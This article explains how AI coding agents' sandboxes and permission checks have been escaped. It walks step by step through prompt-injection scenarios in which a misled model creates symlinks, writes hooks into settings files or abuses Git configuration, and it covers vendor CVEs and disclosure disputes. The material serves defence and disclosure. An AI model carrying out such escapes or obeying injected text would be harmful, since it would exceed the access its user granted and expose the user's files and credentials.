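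Moving a session to a new directory can change its instructions and configuration as well as its writable area. Codex drops instruction files that apply only to the old directory and loads those for the new one. Claude Code loads the new directory's permission rules, hooks and MCP servers. If the model could run `/cd`, an attacker could use prompt injection to move the session to a directory containing instructions the attacker had written. Anthropic says the model can't run the command in Claude Code.

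### Roots requested by a repository

Keeping sandbox settings in the repository saves each developer from configuring them, for example when every developer's build writes to the same cache directory. But it also lets the author of an unfamiliar repository ask for access to the user's home directory.

Claude Code's trust dialog covers this case and lists the working directories that the project's settings would add. The local settings file, `.claude/settings.local.json`, normally belongs to the user and takes effect without the dialog. An attacker could try to avoid the dialog by committing a file with that name. If git tracks the file, Claude Code treats it as part of the repository and applies it only after the user grants trust.

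A repository's settings can also loosen the sandbox, for instance by adding paths to `allowWrite`. In Claude Code 2.1.285 and later, administrators can prevent this by turning on the sandbox and forbidding commands from running outside it. Claude Code then accepts loosening settings only from the administrator, the user's own settings or the command line, but still applies the repository's restrictions. A repository can never switch off the sandbox's file restrictions altogether.

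Cursor reads a `sandbox.json` from the repository as well as the user's own, and combines their writable paths. Neither file can remove a path that the other has added. An administrator's list of permitted network domains replaces everyone else's, but an administrator's list of writable paths only adds to the others. None of these lists can make Cursor's own protected paths writable. The file's documentation doesn't mention a prompt showing users which directories a repository has requested, so it is worth reading the repository's file before letting the agent work on unfamiliar code.

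Some roots come from a file in the working directory rather than from a setting or parameter. A linked Git worktree, for example, is a second working copy of a repository that shares its history with the main one. The history is in the main repository's `.git` directory, outside the worktree, and a small file in the worktree points to it. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write to that shared directory so that they can make commits, but keeps its hooks and configuration read-only. Codex makes both the pointer file and the directory it leads to read-only. An agent that grants write access based on such a file has to protect it as carefully as a setting, because changing the file could move the sandbox boundary.

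### Requests from the model

The model often reaches a step that needs another directory before the user is aware of the need. It can request access without being able to grant it. The agent program must then show the user the directory's resolved path and leave the policy unchanged until the user agrees.

A user's approval can cover much more than one directory. If a sandboxed command fails in Cursor, the user can choose to rerun it with no sandbox restrictions. In Claude Code, the model can retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, usually after a prompt or a classifier's review. Suppose Ana lets a build run outside the sandbox because it has to write to a cache. The build and every script it starts can then write anywhere her account can. Adding the cache as a writable path would also let the build write to it, while keeping the sandbox's other limits.

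Codex's approval prompts for permission requests fall under a category called `request_permissions`. Users can set Codex to reject these requests automatically or pass them to a reviewer agent. With a reviewer agent, a second model decides whether the first may have wider access, and the user may never see the requested directory. OpenAI's default reviewer policy denies critical-risk actions and requires sufficient user authorization for high-risk ones. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't go ahead.

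That arrangement is still safer than the old working-directory parameters, which changed the boundary without review. But it again depends partly on a model's judgment, and an injection that has misled the coding agent may also influence how the agent describes its request to the reviewer. For unattended work, it is safer for the user to choose the roots before the session starts and for the program to refuse any request to add more.

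## Shell commands and file tools under different rules

Even with the right writable roots, a sandbox confines only the processes that run inside it, and Claude Code's file tools run outside it. In its guide for staff and students, the University of Vermont says the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code merges a permission rule that denies reading a directory, such as `~/notes`, into the sandbox's configuration, so the rule blocks both the Read tool and sandboxed commands. The sandbox's own `denyRead` setting doesn't restrict the Read tool, so a permission rule is the better choice for a directory that the agent should never read.

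For writing, the split can be more dangerous, because a command and a file tool can together do something that neither can do alone.

### A link that one side made and the other followed

GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes such an escape in Claude Code. The HackerOne user philts reported the flaw, which Anthropic published in April 2026 and fixed in version 2.1.64.

Suppose a prompt injection in a web page has misled the model while it works in `shop`. The model runs a sandboxed command that creates a symbolic link in `shop` to a directory outside it. The kernel allows this because the link is only a new entry in `shop`, where the command may write. If the command then tried to write through the link, the kernel would resolve it to a location outside the writable roots and block the write.

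Next, the model called the file tool to write to a path that went through the link. Claude Code treated that path as part of the workspace and wrote the file without asking Ana. The agent program's own process was not sandboxed, so the kernel followed the link and wrote to the directory outside the workspace.

| Action | Sandboxed command | File tool before 2.1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Create a link that leads out of the workspace | Kernel allowed it | Had no function for this |
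| Write to the outside directory by its own path | Kernel refused | Could not do so independently |
| Write to the outside directory through the link | Kernel refused | Wrote without asking |

*Bad Vibes*, a talk by Ashkenazi and Tsukerman at the security conference Black Hat Asia 2026, describes the same division in coding agents generally. A sandboxed process can create a link that it can't follow out of the sandbox, but the file tools, which can't create links, can follow it. Each part would therefore have passed a test of its own. A tester could catch the flaw only by using a command to create the link and a file tool to write through it.

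According to the two researchers, following links wasn't a security issue before agents had sandboxes. An attacker who could run an unsandboxed command could write to the target directly, without a link. That is true for links the agent creates, but a cloned repository could always contain links of its own, so an attacker could supply one without running a command.

In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, sandboxed commands run without a prompt, even when the user has chosen Manual mode for everything else, because the sandbox should contain any damage. A command could therefore create the link without Ana knowing. Manual mode still asks before file edits, so the flaw probably mattered most to people who had let Claude Code accept edits automatically, though the advisory doesn't limit it to them.

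GCVE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) lists severity scores of 7.7 from GitHub and 10.0, the maximum, from the US standards agency NIST. The two used different editions of CVSS, but they also disagreed about where the harm occurred. NIST counted the escape as harm beyond the vulnerable component, while GitHub counted all the harm within it. NIST's reading fits the purpose of a sandbox better. However, GitHub's score accounts for conditions that must already hold on the machine. In this case the sandbox had to be on, and Claude Code's is off by default, so many users had no sandbox to escape from.

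### One change on either side

Anthropic could have prevented the escape by changing only the file tool. If the program resolves the path before checking whether the write needs approval, it detects that the target is outside the workspace and prompts Ana. The sandboxed command can still create the link, but the link no longer allows a write outside the workspace without a prompt.

The code that checks paths has to handle new files, because a path that doesn't exist yet can't be resolved in the ordinary way. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that most agents returned the original path when resolution failed, which is the mistake behind Cursor's CVE-2026-50549. The code also has to check the location again when it opens the file, since a sandboxed background process may change the link after the first check.

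A change to the sandbox alone would also have worked if it could stop commands from creating links that lead outside, but the kernel's tools are too coarse for this. Landlock has a separate permission for creating symbolic links, but it covers every link in a directory, whatever its target. A seccomp filter can block the system call that creates a link but can't read the path passed to it. The sandbox would therefore have to ban all new links, and installing an ordinary JavaScript package would often fail.

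Checking each link's target when the link is created wouldn't be enough either, because a relative link to another directory in the workspace can point outside the workspace once someone moves the link up a level. Banning new links would have prevented this escape, but the file tool would have remained just as vulnerable to the links that Git created when Ana cloned the project.

Alternatively, the file tool's writes can go through the same sandbox as the shell commands. Bolin did this for Codex's patches in 2025. Both then have the same limits, so it no longer matters whether the file tool or a shell command created the link.

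Neither GitLab nor GCVE records whether Anthropic changed the file tool or the shell sandbox. Claude Code's current behavior suggests it was the file tool. Anthropic says Claude Code doesn't automatically approve a write when a directory in the file's path is a link out of the workspace, even in the mode that accepts edits. Anthropic's description of the sandbox doesn't mention a ban on creating links.

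### Other unsandboxed code that relies on the workspace

Like file tools, Claude Code's hooks and language servers (programs that analyze code for an editor) work outside the sandbox on files that sandboxed commands can change. They run with the user's full access, so if one of them opens a path that a sandboxed command has replaced with a link, the same kind of escape is possible.

The code that builds the sandbox runs outside it too. Before each command, this code usually resolves links in the writable roots, because the sandbox's rules apply to real paths. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found a case in which one sandboxed command could influence this step and make the rules for the next command far too permissive. A program can avoid this by resolving its roots before any command has run. It should then refuse to start a command if a root has since come to resolve to a different path.

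In July 2026, three months after the link flaw became public, Anthropic disclosed another escape between components. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), Claude Code wrongly allowed a Git worktree to be named `.git`, which Git reserves for a repository's own data, and let a session move to worktrees outside the sandbox's context.

An attacker could combine this flaw with links and a Git feature that starts a helper program to look for changed files, in order to change files in the user's home directory and run code outside the sandbox. The attack required the user to clone a malicious repository. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

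Users can open a similar gap themselves. Claude Code's `excludedCommands` setting lists commands to run outside the sandbox, for programs such as Docker that don't work inside it. Anthropic warns against excluding an interpreter or a script in the working directory, because Claude would be allowed both to edit the script and to run it outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

Allow rules can have the same effect. If Ana has a rule allowing a command and the command fails in the sandbox, the same rule lets Claude Code retry it outside the sandbox without prompting her. She can prevent these retries by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. For both settings, Claude Code uses the text of the command to decide whether to sandbox it.

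### Judging a command by its text

With no sandbox active, the text is nearly all the program has. Before a command runs, Claude Code has to decide whether it can go ahead without a prompt. Leaving out auto mode, the current procedure is roughly this:

1. Split the line into separate commands wherever a separator such as `&&`, `;` or `|` joins them.
2. Remove wrappers such as `timeout` and `nohup`, whose only job is to run another command.
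3. Compare each remaining command with the user's rules and with a built-in list of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `cat`.
4. Work out which files the line names for reading or writing, and apply the file rules to them.
5. Ask the user if any part needs approval, or if the analysis can't parse the line.

Shell commands are difficult to check because a shell is a programming language, and it rewrites a command before running it. It replaces variables with their values and wildcards with lists of file names. If one of those names begins with a hyphen, the program may treat it as an option. Claude Code therefore asks for approval before it runs `find`, `sort`, `sed` or `git` with an unquoted wildcard, since a file name could turn a harmless search into a deletion.

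The command `ls` only lists files, but the shell can redirect its output to a file. The shell opens that file itself, before `ls` starts, and normally erases its contents. A check that only looks up `ls` in a list of safe commands will therefore miss a line that overwrites a user's notes.

An earlier command on the same line can change the working directory. If a line first moves to `/home/ana/notes` and then writes to `todo.txt`, a check that still resolves names from `/home/ana/shop` will approve a write to `/home/ana/shop/todo.txt`, but the command will write to `/home/ana/notes/todo.txt`. A check can easily follow the change if the line names a fixed directory. If the name comes from a variable, or the move happens only when another command succeeds, the text alone may not show where the write will go. Claude Code asks the user when it can't determine where a redirect leads after a directory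 change.

Many programs that normally print to the screen can also write to disk. `sort` has an option that names an output file, and `find` can delete the files it finds. `sed` is worse because it can change files in place and its instructions form a small language that includes writing to other files. A check must account for all of this for every program on its list, including short options that users can run together. The details also differ between the macOS and Linux versions of the same program.

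Zsh, the default shell on macOS, accepts most Bash commands but also has its own syntax. A check written for Bash may fail to parse a line that uses this syntax, which is safe as long as the program then asks the user for approval. It is more dangerous if the check parses the line but misinterprets it, because no error occurs to trigger the prompt.

On Windows, Google's Gemini CLI was supposed to parse PowerShell commands into a tree and compare each one with the user's list of permitted commands. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that, because of a bug, it always started the older Windows shell, `cmd`, and compared only the beginning of the line with the list. A forbidden command could therefore run if it followed a permitted one on the same line.

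After Google's initial fix, Gemini CLI found both commands. But PowerShell can also call functions in .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, and its parser doesn't class those calls as commands. Gemini CLI collected only commands from the parse tree, so the list it checked left out the .NET calls, even though the parser had worked correctly.

For some commands, no analysis of the text can show which files they will read. A recursive search names only a directory but reads every file below it, and Anthropic says read-deny rules don't cover files reached this way. UT Austin's lecture slides describe rules about command text as "guardrails against accidents". The slides also say that a rule against reading `~/.ssh` can't stop `cat` from printing a key, which is slightly overstated because Claude Code now applies such rules to `cat`.

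### Three Claude Code advisories from February 2026

In the first week of February 2026, Anthropic disclosed three flaws of this kind that it had already fixed. The first affected Claude Code's write protection for certain workspace folders, including `.claude`, which holds its project settings. According to OSV's *GHSA-66q4-vfjg-2qhh* (2026), Claude Code did not properly validate directory changes followed by writes to a protected folder (CVE-2026-25722). If the agent moved into the folder first, it could create or change files there without the user's confirmation.

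This probably happened because the file's path no longer included the protected folder's name once the command had moved into that folder. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.57.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-25723, involved a pipe, which passes one command's output to the next. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026) explains that Claude Code didn't properly validate commands that piped `echo` output to `sed`. This let the agent write to `.claude` and to paths outside the project. Version 2.0.55 fixed the flaw.

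An attacker could exploit the flaw only if the user had turned on "accept edits". Ashkenazi and Tsukerman note that this mode also approved commands that move or copy files within the workspace. The program has to find the destination in the text of such commands, whereas a file tool receives the path as a separate parameter.

In the third case, a check for Bash commands misparsed Zsh syntax. Zsh has special notation to force "clobbering", which means overwriting an existing file through a redirect. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) describes how Claude Code's error in parsing that notation let the agent write outside the working directory without a prompt. The flaw affected only Zsh users, but that includes almost everyone on a Mac. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.74.

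None of the three records explains how the new code works. A fix for one piece of notation can be very narrow, and the repeated problems with `sed` are a reason to doubt that these fixes cover more. OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025) had already described an error in how Claude Code parsed `sed` commands, which let the agent write to any file on the machine (CVE-2025-64755). It dates from November 2025, less than three months before the record about `sed` and pipes.

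RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security reported CVE-2025-66032, which came between the two. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), Claude Code mishandled short options and `IFS`, a shell variable that determines which characters separate words, so an attacker could run arbitrary code through a command that Claude Code treated as read-only. Version 1.0.93 fixed this.

Anthropic has since made the check more cautious and more detailed. Claude Code prompts the user about any command that it can't fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. It also prompts for a command that sets `IFS`, even if the rest of the command only reads. But the list of cases keeps growing. Long after the February fixes, Claude Code began to check files used for input redirection (version 2.1.257) and files written by `tee`, a program that copies its input to a file (version 2.1.269). Both are ordinary shell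 features that a developer might use every day.

### Command-parsing flaws in 16 products

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's survey lists 26 reports of command-injection flaws across 16 products. They use the term for ways to make an agent run a command that its list of automatically approved commands should have blocked. The category is broader than writing outside the workspace, but an unsandboxed command that runs without approval can open any file the user can.

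The figures count reports to vendors, not separate causes. Seven of the 26 reports had CVE IDs, but five of those IDs were only reserved and had no public record yet. The survey also counts file-system flaws and sandbox escapes separately. The table shows the five products with at least one sandbox escape, followed by the totals for all products.

| Product | Command injection | File-system flaws | Sandbox escapes |
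|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Codex | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Cursor | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini CLI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Google Antigravity | None listed | 3 | 2 |
| All products | 26 | 43 | 13 |

The full survey's rows for file-system flaws add up to 42, one fewer than its stated total. Using 42 brings the total for the three categories to 81, which matches the researchers' remark that they had made more than 81 reports before they stopped counting. The talk's abstract, on Thinkst's *Bad Vibes* (2026), gives an earlier figure of more than 70 vulnerabilities.

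The researchers don't give the number of products they tested, so the survey can't show what share of coding agents has these flaws. The 16 products also aren't fully independent. Roo Code began as a copy of the open-source agent Cline, and Kilo Code as a copy of Roo Code, so a single mistake in Cline could account for several entries. But the list also includes products that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon developed separately.

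A product with fewer reports is not necessarily safer. Codex has one report of command injection and Claude Code has four. Codex may have fewer because it turns its sandbox on by default and depends less on inspecting commands, or because researchers spent less time on it. Its three reported sandbox escapes suggest that researchers looked closely, and that the sandbox shifted some of the risk from command injection to sandbox escapes.

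## Sandbox settings stored where the agent can write

A sandbox can keep every write inside the workspace and still fail to contain the agent, because some files in the workspace control the agent. Claude Code reads a project's settings from `.claude/settings.json`. That file can grant permissions and define hooks, which Claude Code runs outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

Suppose a prompt injection leads the model to run a sandboxed command that adds a hook to this file in Ana's `shop` directory. The path contains no links or `..`, and the file is in the workspace, so even a perfect path check would allow the write. A sandbox that enforced only the workspace boundary would allow it too. Claude Code would later read the file and run the hook.

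Vendors could avoid this by keeping all settings outside the workspace, but teams want to share settings through version control. The sandbox therefore needs to make some paths inside the workspace read-only to commands.

### A settings file that did not exist yet

Claude Code's Linux sandbox had such an exception, but it depended on whether the file existed. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, describe how the flaw (CVE-2026-25725) worked:

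1. When the sandbox started, Claude Code made the project directory writable.
2. If `.claude/settings.json` existed, Claude Code mounted it read-only.
3. If the file didn't exist, Claude Code added no restriction, and the `.claude` directory stayed writable.

Claude Code doesn't create this file by default, so most projects had no protection. A sandboxed command could create the file and define a hook in it. The hook then ran outside the sandbox every time the user started Claude Code in that project.

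The trust dialog probably gave little protection, because the user would normally have accepted it before the agent created the file. Kalendarov and colleagues at the security company Cymulate found that hooks ran without confirmation or notification.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), the sandbox explicitly protected a neighbouring file, `.claude/settings.local.json`. Claude Code's sandbox panel saves the user's choices in that file, so it often exists by the time a command runs. A developer testing the sandbox on their own machine could easily have had both files and seen both protections work.

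The researchers reported the flaw on 5 January 2026 and say Anthropic deployed a fix 16 days later. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) lists 2.1.2 as the fixed version. The flaw's severity score is 7.7. Users who couldn't update could work around it by creating a harmless settings file before starting the sandbox, so that the sandbox had a file to protect.

### Protecting files before they exist

Bubblewrap protects a path by mounting something read-only over it, but Linux can only mount over a file or directory that exists. If the path doesn't exist, the simplest code skips the mount. On macOS, Seatbelt applies rules to path names, so a profile can forbid writes to a file that doesn't exist.

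Anthropic says that on Linux, Claude Code's sandbox now creates an empty read-only file in place of a missing settings file while a command runs, then removes it. If the session is killed before then, the placeholder remains, and Claude Code can't save settings at that path until the user deletes it.

Codex mounts `/dev/null`, an empty device, over the first missing part of a protected path, so a command can't create `.codex`, the directory for a project's Codex settings, or anything below it. Using the same method for `.git` can change how Git looks for a repository, because of the empty placeholder on the real disk. According to the *Commit graph*, Bolin decided in April 2026 that the Linux sandbox should skip its automatic protection for a missing `.git` or `.agents` directory but keep it for a missing `.codex`.

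A sound rule protects every path where the agent program looks for settings, even if no file exists there yet. It must also stop a command from renaming the parent directory and putting a new one in its place.

In the working directory and the directories above it, Anthropic's sandbox currently blocks writes to settings files, the project's list of MCP servers, and the directories that hold skills, subagents, commands and hooks. If a link appears where a protected settings file should be, the sandbox also blocks writes to the link's target, starting with the next command. Users can't exempt any of these paths with an allow rule.

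This protection blocks some ordinary work. If Ana asks the agent to switch to another Git branch and the switch would replace a protected file, the command fails in the sandbox. She then has to run it herself or let the agent run it outside the sandbox.

### Cymulate's results for three agents

Kalendarov and colleagues looked for the same weakness in Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. They call it "configuration-based sandbox escape", in which sandboxed code changes a file that the agent program later trusts outside the sandbox. Their tests assumed that an attacker already controlled what ran in the sandbox, so they don't measure how often an injection would give an attacker that control.

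| Agent | Result | Vendor's response, according to Cymulate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sandboxed code could create a missing settings file | Fixed, with a bounty |
| Gemini CLI | Sandboxed code could reach some of the program's own configuration and credentials, and startup on Windows relied too much on the project's contents | Acknowledged on 7 January 2026, but no fix or decision by 7 April |
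| Codex CLI | The patch tool could create a missing `.codex` directory | Closed as "informational" |

In Codex, a settings file in the new directory could turn off the sandbox for the next session. It could also name a notification command, which Codex ran outside the sandbox even when the sandbox was on, so a user who checked the sandbox setting would have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI closed the report eight days after receiving it, saying that prompt injection was out of scope and that changes to the settings file needed the user's approval. The researchers replied that Codex required approval only if the directory already existed. They received no answer, and the report stayed closed.

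OpenAI had changed the code before Cymulate published its study on 7 April. According to a commit of 26 March, reproduced in *codex-linux-sandbox*, the agent could write its first files to the `.codex` directory without the usual approval if the directory was missing. The commit blocks this on macOS and Linux and adds tests. It doesn't mention Cymulate, but it confirms the behaviour Cymulate described. Cymulate's "not fixed" label was therefore out of date for the code, although users still had to wait for a release with the change.

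OpenAI's documentation was slower to change. In June 2026, OpenAI still described `.codex` as read-only "when it exists as a directory".

The researchers also used `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions that Codex gives the model at startup. The file's text only influences the model, although the researchers describe Codex as executing it. The file became dangerous in their test because the settings file had already turned the sandbox off.

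Kalendarov and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI built their sandboxes differently, but all three let sandboxed code write to some of the sandbox's own configuration. They also conclude that Anthropic takes security research more seriously than the other two companies do. One family of flaws at three companies is weak evidence for such a broad judgment, especially since OpenAI fixed the problem despite closing the report.

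### Hooks written for another agent

Cursor can use hooks written in Claude Code's format, but it ran them without the approval it normally required for commands. According to GCVE (2026), versions before 3.0.0 could run hook commands from a workspace's `.claude/settings.local.json` when the agent finished a turn, without the user restarting anything (CVE-2026-48124).

Claude Code's sandbox had protected this same file but missed the one beside it. Cursor treated the file as an ordinary project file when the agent wrote to it, then as trusted configuration when Cursor's hook system read it. Cohen (2026) argues in *The hook was already in the workspace* that a product needs to protect a format borrowed from another product as it protects its own. That seems clearly right, since a command does the same damage whichever file it comes from.

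This problem can arise when a developer uses two agents on one project, even if neither agent reads the other's files. Each sandbox is likely to protect the files its own program reads, but the sandbox's developers may not know which files the other program trusts.

The hook could reach Cursor in two ways that need different fixes. The agent could create the settings file after an injection, which a write restriction would stop. A malicious project could also include the file, so the agent wouldn't have to write it. For that case, Cohen recommends a prompt that shows the command and the file it came from. Running hooks in the same sandbox as other commands would be safer still, because it would also limit a hook the user approved by mistake.

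Cursor disclosed the flaw on 15 June 2026, with a severity score of 8.5. There is no public explanation of how version 3.0.0 changed the hook system.

### A Git directory with another name

A repository's Git configuration, normally kept in the `.git` directory, can specify programs for Git to run. Tenable's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) describes an early flaw in how Cursor protected this configuration. Before version 2.5, the agent could write to Git settings, including hooks, and Git would later run the agent's code outside the sandbox.

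Cursor's macOS sandbox had a rule against writing to `.git/config`. *Git directories do not have to be called .git* (Cohen, 2026) found that the rule covered only directories named `.git`. Git allows a repository to keep its data in a directory with a different name and use a small `.git` file to point to it. The agent could therefore write configuration in such a directory.

The agent also didn't have to run Git itself, because Cursor's built-in Git extension runs outside the sandbox and looks for repositories in the workspace. When the extension found the new one, it ran Git to check the repository's status, and Git started a helper program named in the configuration. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0.

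Canonicalization would have helped with Cursor's earlier flaw involving capital letters, but not with this one, because the path to the renamed directory was already canonical. Git treated the files there the same way as those in `.git`.

A sandbox has to identify a Git directory the way Git does. If a `.git` file points to another directory, the sandbox must protect that directory too, as Codex's does. Git also recognizes a Git directory by certain entries in it, including a file called `HEAD`. Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from creating these entries at the top of the project, so that the project directory itself can't become a Git directory. On Linux, it deletes any that appear while a command is running.

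Zed protects Git metadata even if the user grants the agent unrestricted permission to write files. This default is sensible because a person who approves broad write access is probably thinking of documents and build output, and may not know that Git's configuration can start programs.

Cohen also recommends changing the Git extension so that it turns off helper programs when it inspects a newly found repository and asks the user before trusting it. This would still work if the sandbox missed a way of creating repositories.

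### Pillar's case for a wider boundary

Cohen works for Pillar Security, which published seven findings of this sort in July 2026. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sandbox around an agent has three layers: what the agent can run, what it can write, and what unsandboxed programs later do with the files it writes. Vendors have concentrated on the first two. According to Pillar, an agent can do damage through any file it can write that the host later trusts, so vendors have to treat those files as part of the boundary.

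One finding is an ordinary example of the third layer. Cursor's Python extension finds the Python interpreters in a project and runs each one to collect information about it, so that the user can choose between them. The agent could replace the interpreter in a project's virtual environment, and the extension would run the replacement outside the sandbox. The agent changed only a file in the workspace, and the extension was working normally. Cursor has fixed this too.

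Pillar states that in almost every case the agent only had to write something for a trusted component to use. Its own list supports a weaker claim. Four of the seven findings clearly fit: the Python interpreter, the Git directory, the hook file and a file of editor tasks in Google's Antigravity. The other three have different causes:

- A macOS sandbox profile in Antigravity allowed every operation that it didn't specifically forbid.
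- Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI left a socket open to Docker, a background service that can change files on the host.
- Codex automatically approved a Git command because of its name, without considering what its options could do.

(Google downgraded the severity of both Antigravity reports.)

The Docker case still supports Pillar's broader point about other programs on the machine. A sandboxed agent can act outside the sandbox by sending a request to a powerful service, as well as by leaving a file for another program. A list of protected files would not have prevented this, and the remedy is to block the agent's connection to the service.

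Pillar also sells a product that monitors these handoffs between agents and other programs, so the company has a reason to present them as the central problem, but the fixed bugs are still real.

### Boundary flaws and ordinary project code

Pillar's principle is too broad if taken literally, because an agent that edits source code, tests or build scripts always writes files that something will later run. If Ana asks for a change to `app.js` and then starts the web shop in her own terminal, the agent's code runs with all of her permissions. A sandbox could prevent this only by stopping the agent from writing code.

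It helps to ask which program acts on the file, and whether the user asked it to:

| File the agent writes | Program that acts on it | What starts the program | Where the problem lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings or hooks | The agent program | The next session or the end of a turn | The agent's boundary |
| Git configuration, a Python interpreter | An extension that comes with the editor | An automatic scan | The product's boundary |
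| Git hooks, editor tasks | Git or another editor | A commit, or opening the project | Partly the boundary, partly how projects work |
| Source code, tests, build scripts | The user's own tools | A command from the user | How projects work |

The first row describes a plain bug. If sandboxed code can change the sandbox's settings, the restrictions last only until the program reads those settings again. The vendor wrote both the sandbox and the code that reads the file, so it knows which paths to protect. Claude Code's missing settings file, the `.codex` directory and Cursor's hooks are all examples of this bug.

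The second row is also the vendor's responsibility, even though the extension isn't part of the agent. Ana installed one product, and its sandbox can't contain the agent if another part of the product runs whatever the agent writes. She gave no command from which she could have known that a program was about to start.

Responsibility is harder to assign in the third row. A vendor can protect well-known files, and Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to Git hooks and to the settings directories of two common families of editors. But the vendor can't know every program on Ana's machine that reads a project file and acts on it, and new ones may appear at any time, so a list of protected files will always have gaps. A gap for an obscure tool is less serious than one for the agent's own settings.

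For the last row, Ana has to review the changes before she runs them, or run the project itself in a container or virtual machine that holds nothing valuable. Developers already face this choice with code from strangers, but it is more pressing with an agent, which can change dozens of files in a few minutes. A user who has just watched the tests pass in the sandbox may also feel little need to read every change before running the code elsewhere.

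Protecting files from the agent also doesn't help if the configuration was malicious from the start. On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security published eight ways to make coding agents run code through a project's Git configuration, according to the security vendor grith. They affected seven agents, and vendors had not yet patched four of them. Cloning a repository doesn't copy its Git configuration, so the attacker has to deliver the project in another form, such as an archive.

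In these cases the agent program can guard against the attack when it reads the configuration. In Grith's tests, an attack from a malicious project succeeded both with Git's ordinary settings and with a restriction that Git introduced in 2022. It failed when the calling program set Git to ignore the project's choice of helper program, as Claude Code does on every Git call.

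## Whether vendors count these as vulnerabilities

Most of the escapes described so far begin with hostile material, such as a cloned project, a web page or a reply from an MCP server. Vendors have sometimes responded to reports of these escapes by fixing the faulty check, and sometimes by saying that the user let the material in, even when the reports were very similar. The response affects whether a flaw gets a CVE and whether users hear about it.

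The best comparison comes from the security company Wiz, which reported the same problem to six vendors in February and March 2026 and published it on 8 July. Wiz's *GhostApproval* found that six coding assistants could write through a symbolic link to a file outside the workspace. Their approval prompts, where they had any, did not show the real target.

| Product | Vendor's answer | Fix |
|---|---|---|
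| Amazon Q Developer | Accepted, CVE-2026-12958 | Language server 1.69.0, 27 May 2026 |
| Cursor | Accepted, CVE-2026-50549 | Version 3.0, 2 April 2026 |
| Google Antigravity | Accepted, CVE undecided in July | 22 May 2026 |
| Augment | Acknowledged the report | None announced |
| Windsurf | Acknowledged the report after 113 days | None announced |
| Claude Code | Rejected as outside the threat model | A warning, which Anthropic dates to 5 February 2026 |

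Wiz writes that the majority of vendors treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it, but only three of the six did. The six products also aren't fully independent. According to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Google built Antigravity on code it had licensed from Windsurf, and flaws reported to Windsurf in May 2025 were still in Antigravity that November. Wiz praises Google's response, but Google owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* points out.

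Amazon's flaw was in the language server, the background program that Amazon Q's plugins for several code editors use. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes the flaw as missing symlink validation and offers no workaround, so users have to update.

Augment and Windsurf had stopped responding by the time Wiz published. Forkast reported that neither had released a patch in five months. Neither appears to have announced a fix since, so as of early December 2026 it is safest to assume both products are still vulnerable.

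### Anthropic's rejection

Anthropic told Wiz within a day that a malicious link in a trusted directory was outside Claude Code's threat model, the set of attacks Anthropic commits to defending against. It reasoned that the user confirms trust in the directory before the session starts and, in Wiz's scenario, also confirms the edit.

In a further statement to Wiz on 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic said it had added a symlink warning to the permission dialog as part of its own security hardening. It said the warning shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz reported the issue.

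This appears to conflict with Wiz's account, which lists version 2.1.42, a later release, as affected and says that versions from 2.1.173 warn the user. Anthropic's changelog lists no symlink warning under 5 February, and neither does the copy in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.32*. But vendors often leave security changes out of release notes, so the omission is only weak evidence that no warning was added then. Both accounts could be true if the first version of the warning didn't cover the case that Wiz tested.

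Anthropic has since tightened Claude Code's controls on file writes. ClaudeKit's *Claude Code 2.1.160*, an unofficial summary, reports that from 2 June 2026 the program asks before writing to shell startup files. On 30 October, Anthropic added a setting that makes the file tools refuse every write outside the working directories, whatever the permission mode, so users who turn it on can't approve such a write by mistake.

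Anthropic doesn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability, so there is no advisory identifying the first version that showed the real target. Users have only two version numbers to go on, and these are 141 releases apart.

### What a user agrees to

Anthropic's position is stronger than it first looks. Once a user trusts a folder in Claude Code, the project's hooks and MCP servers can run commands with the user's full access. If Ana trusts a hostile project, its author can use a hook to change her shell startup file without a symbolic link, so fixing the link would not reduce what the attacker can do. Responsibility also has to pass to the user at some point, or every feature that runs a project's own code would be a vulnerability.

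Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces the fullest statement of this model, from Anthropic's reply to another report. Under this model, trust covers the repository's configuration and anything later checked out into the folder, including other branches. Anthropic compares this to VS Code, which also doesn't ask for trust again after a user pulls new code. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* records a similar answer from Anthropic, which treated accepting the trust dialog as consent to the project's whole configuration.

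The opposing argument is that Ana didn't approve the edit that took place if the prompt named a settings file in the project and the write went to a file in her home directory. Anthropic itself tells users to verify proposed changes to critical files, and they can't do that if the prompt names a different file. Her earlier decision to trust `shop` doesn't obviously cover the edit either, because the file that changed isn't in `shop`.

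Anthropic has accepted an argument of this kind before. In September 2025 it published an advisory about the trust dialog, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396 · Npm · @Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code* (2025). The vulnerability lay entirely in the dialog's wording, which did not make clear that answering yes allowed Claude Code to execute files in the folder without asking again. The code that ran the files was not at fault, and Anthropic fixed the problem by rewriting the dialog. The flaw has a severity score of 8.7.

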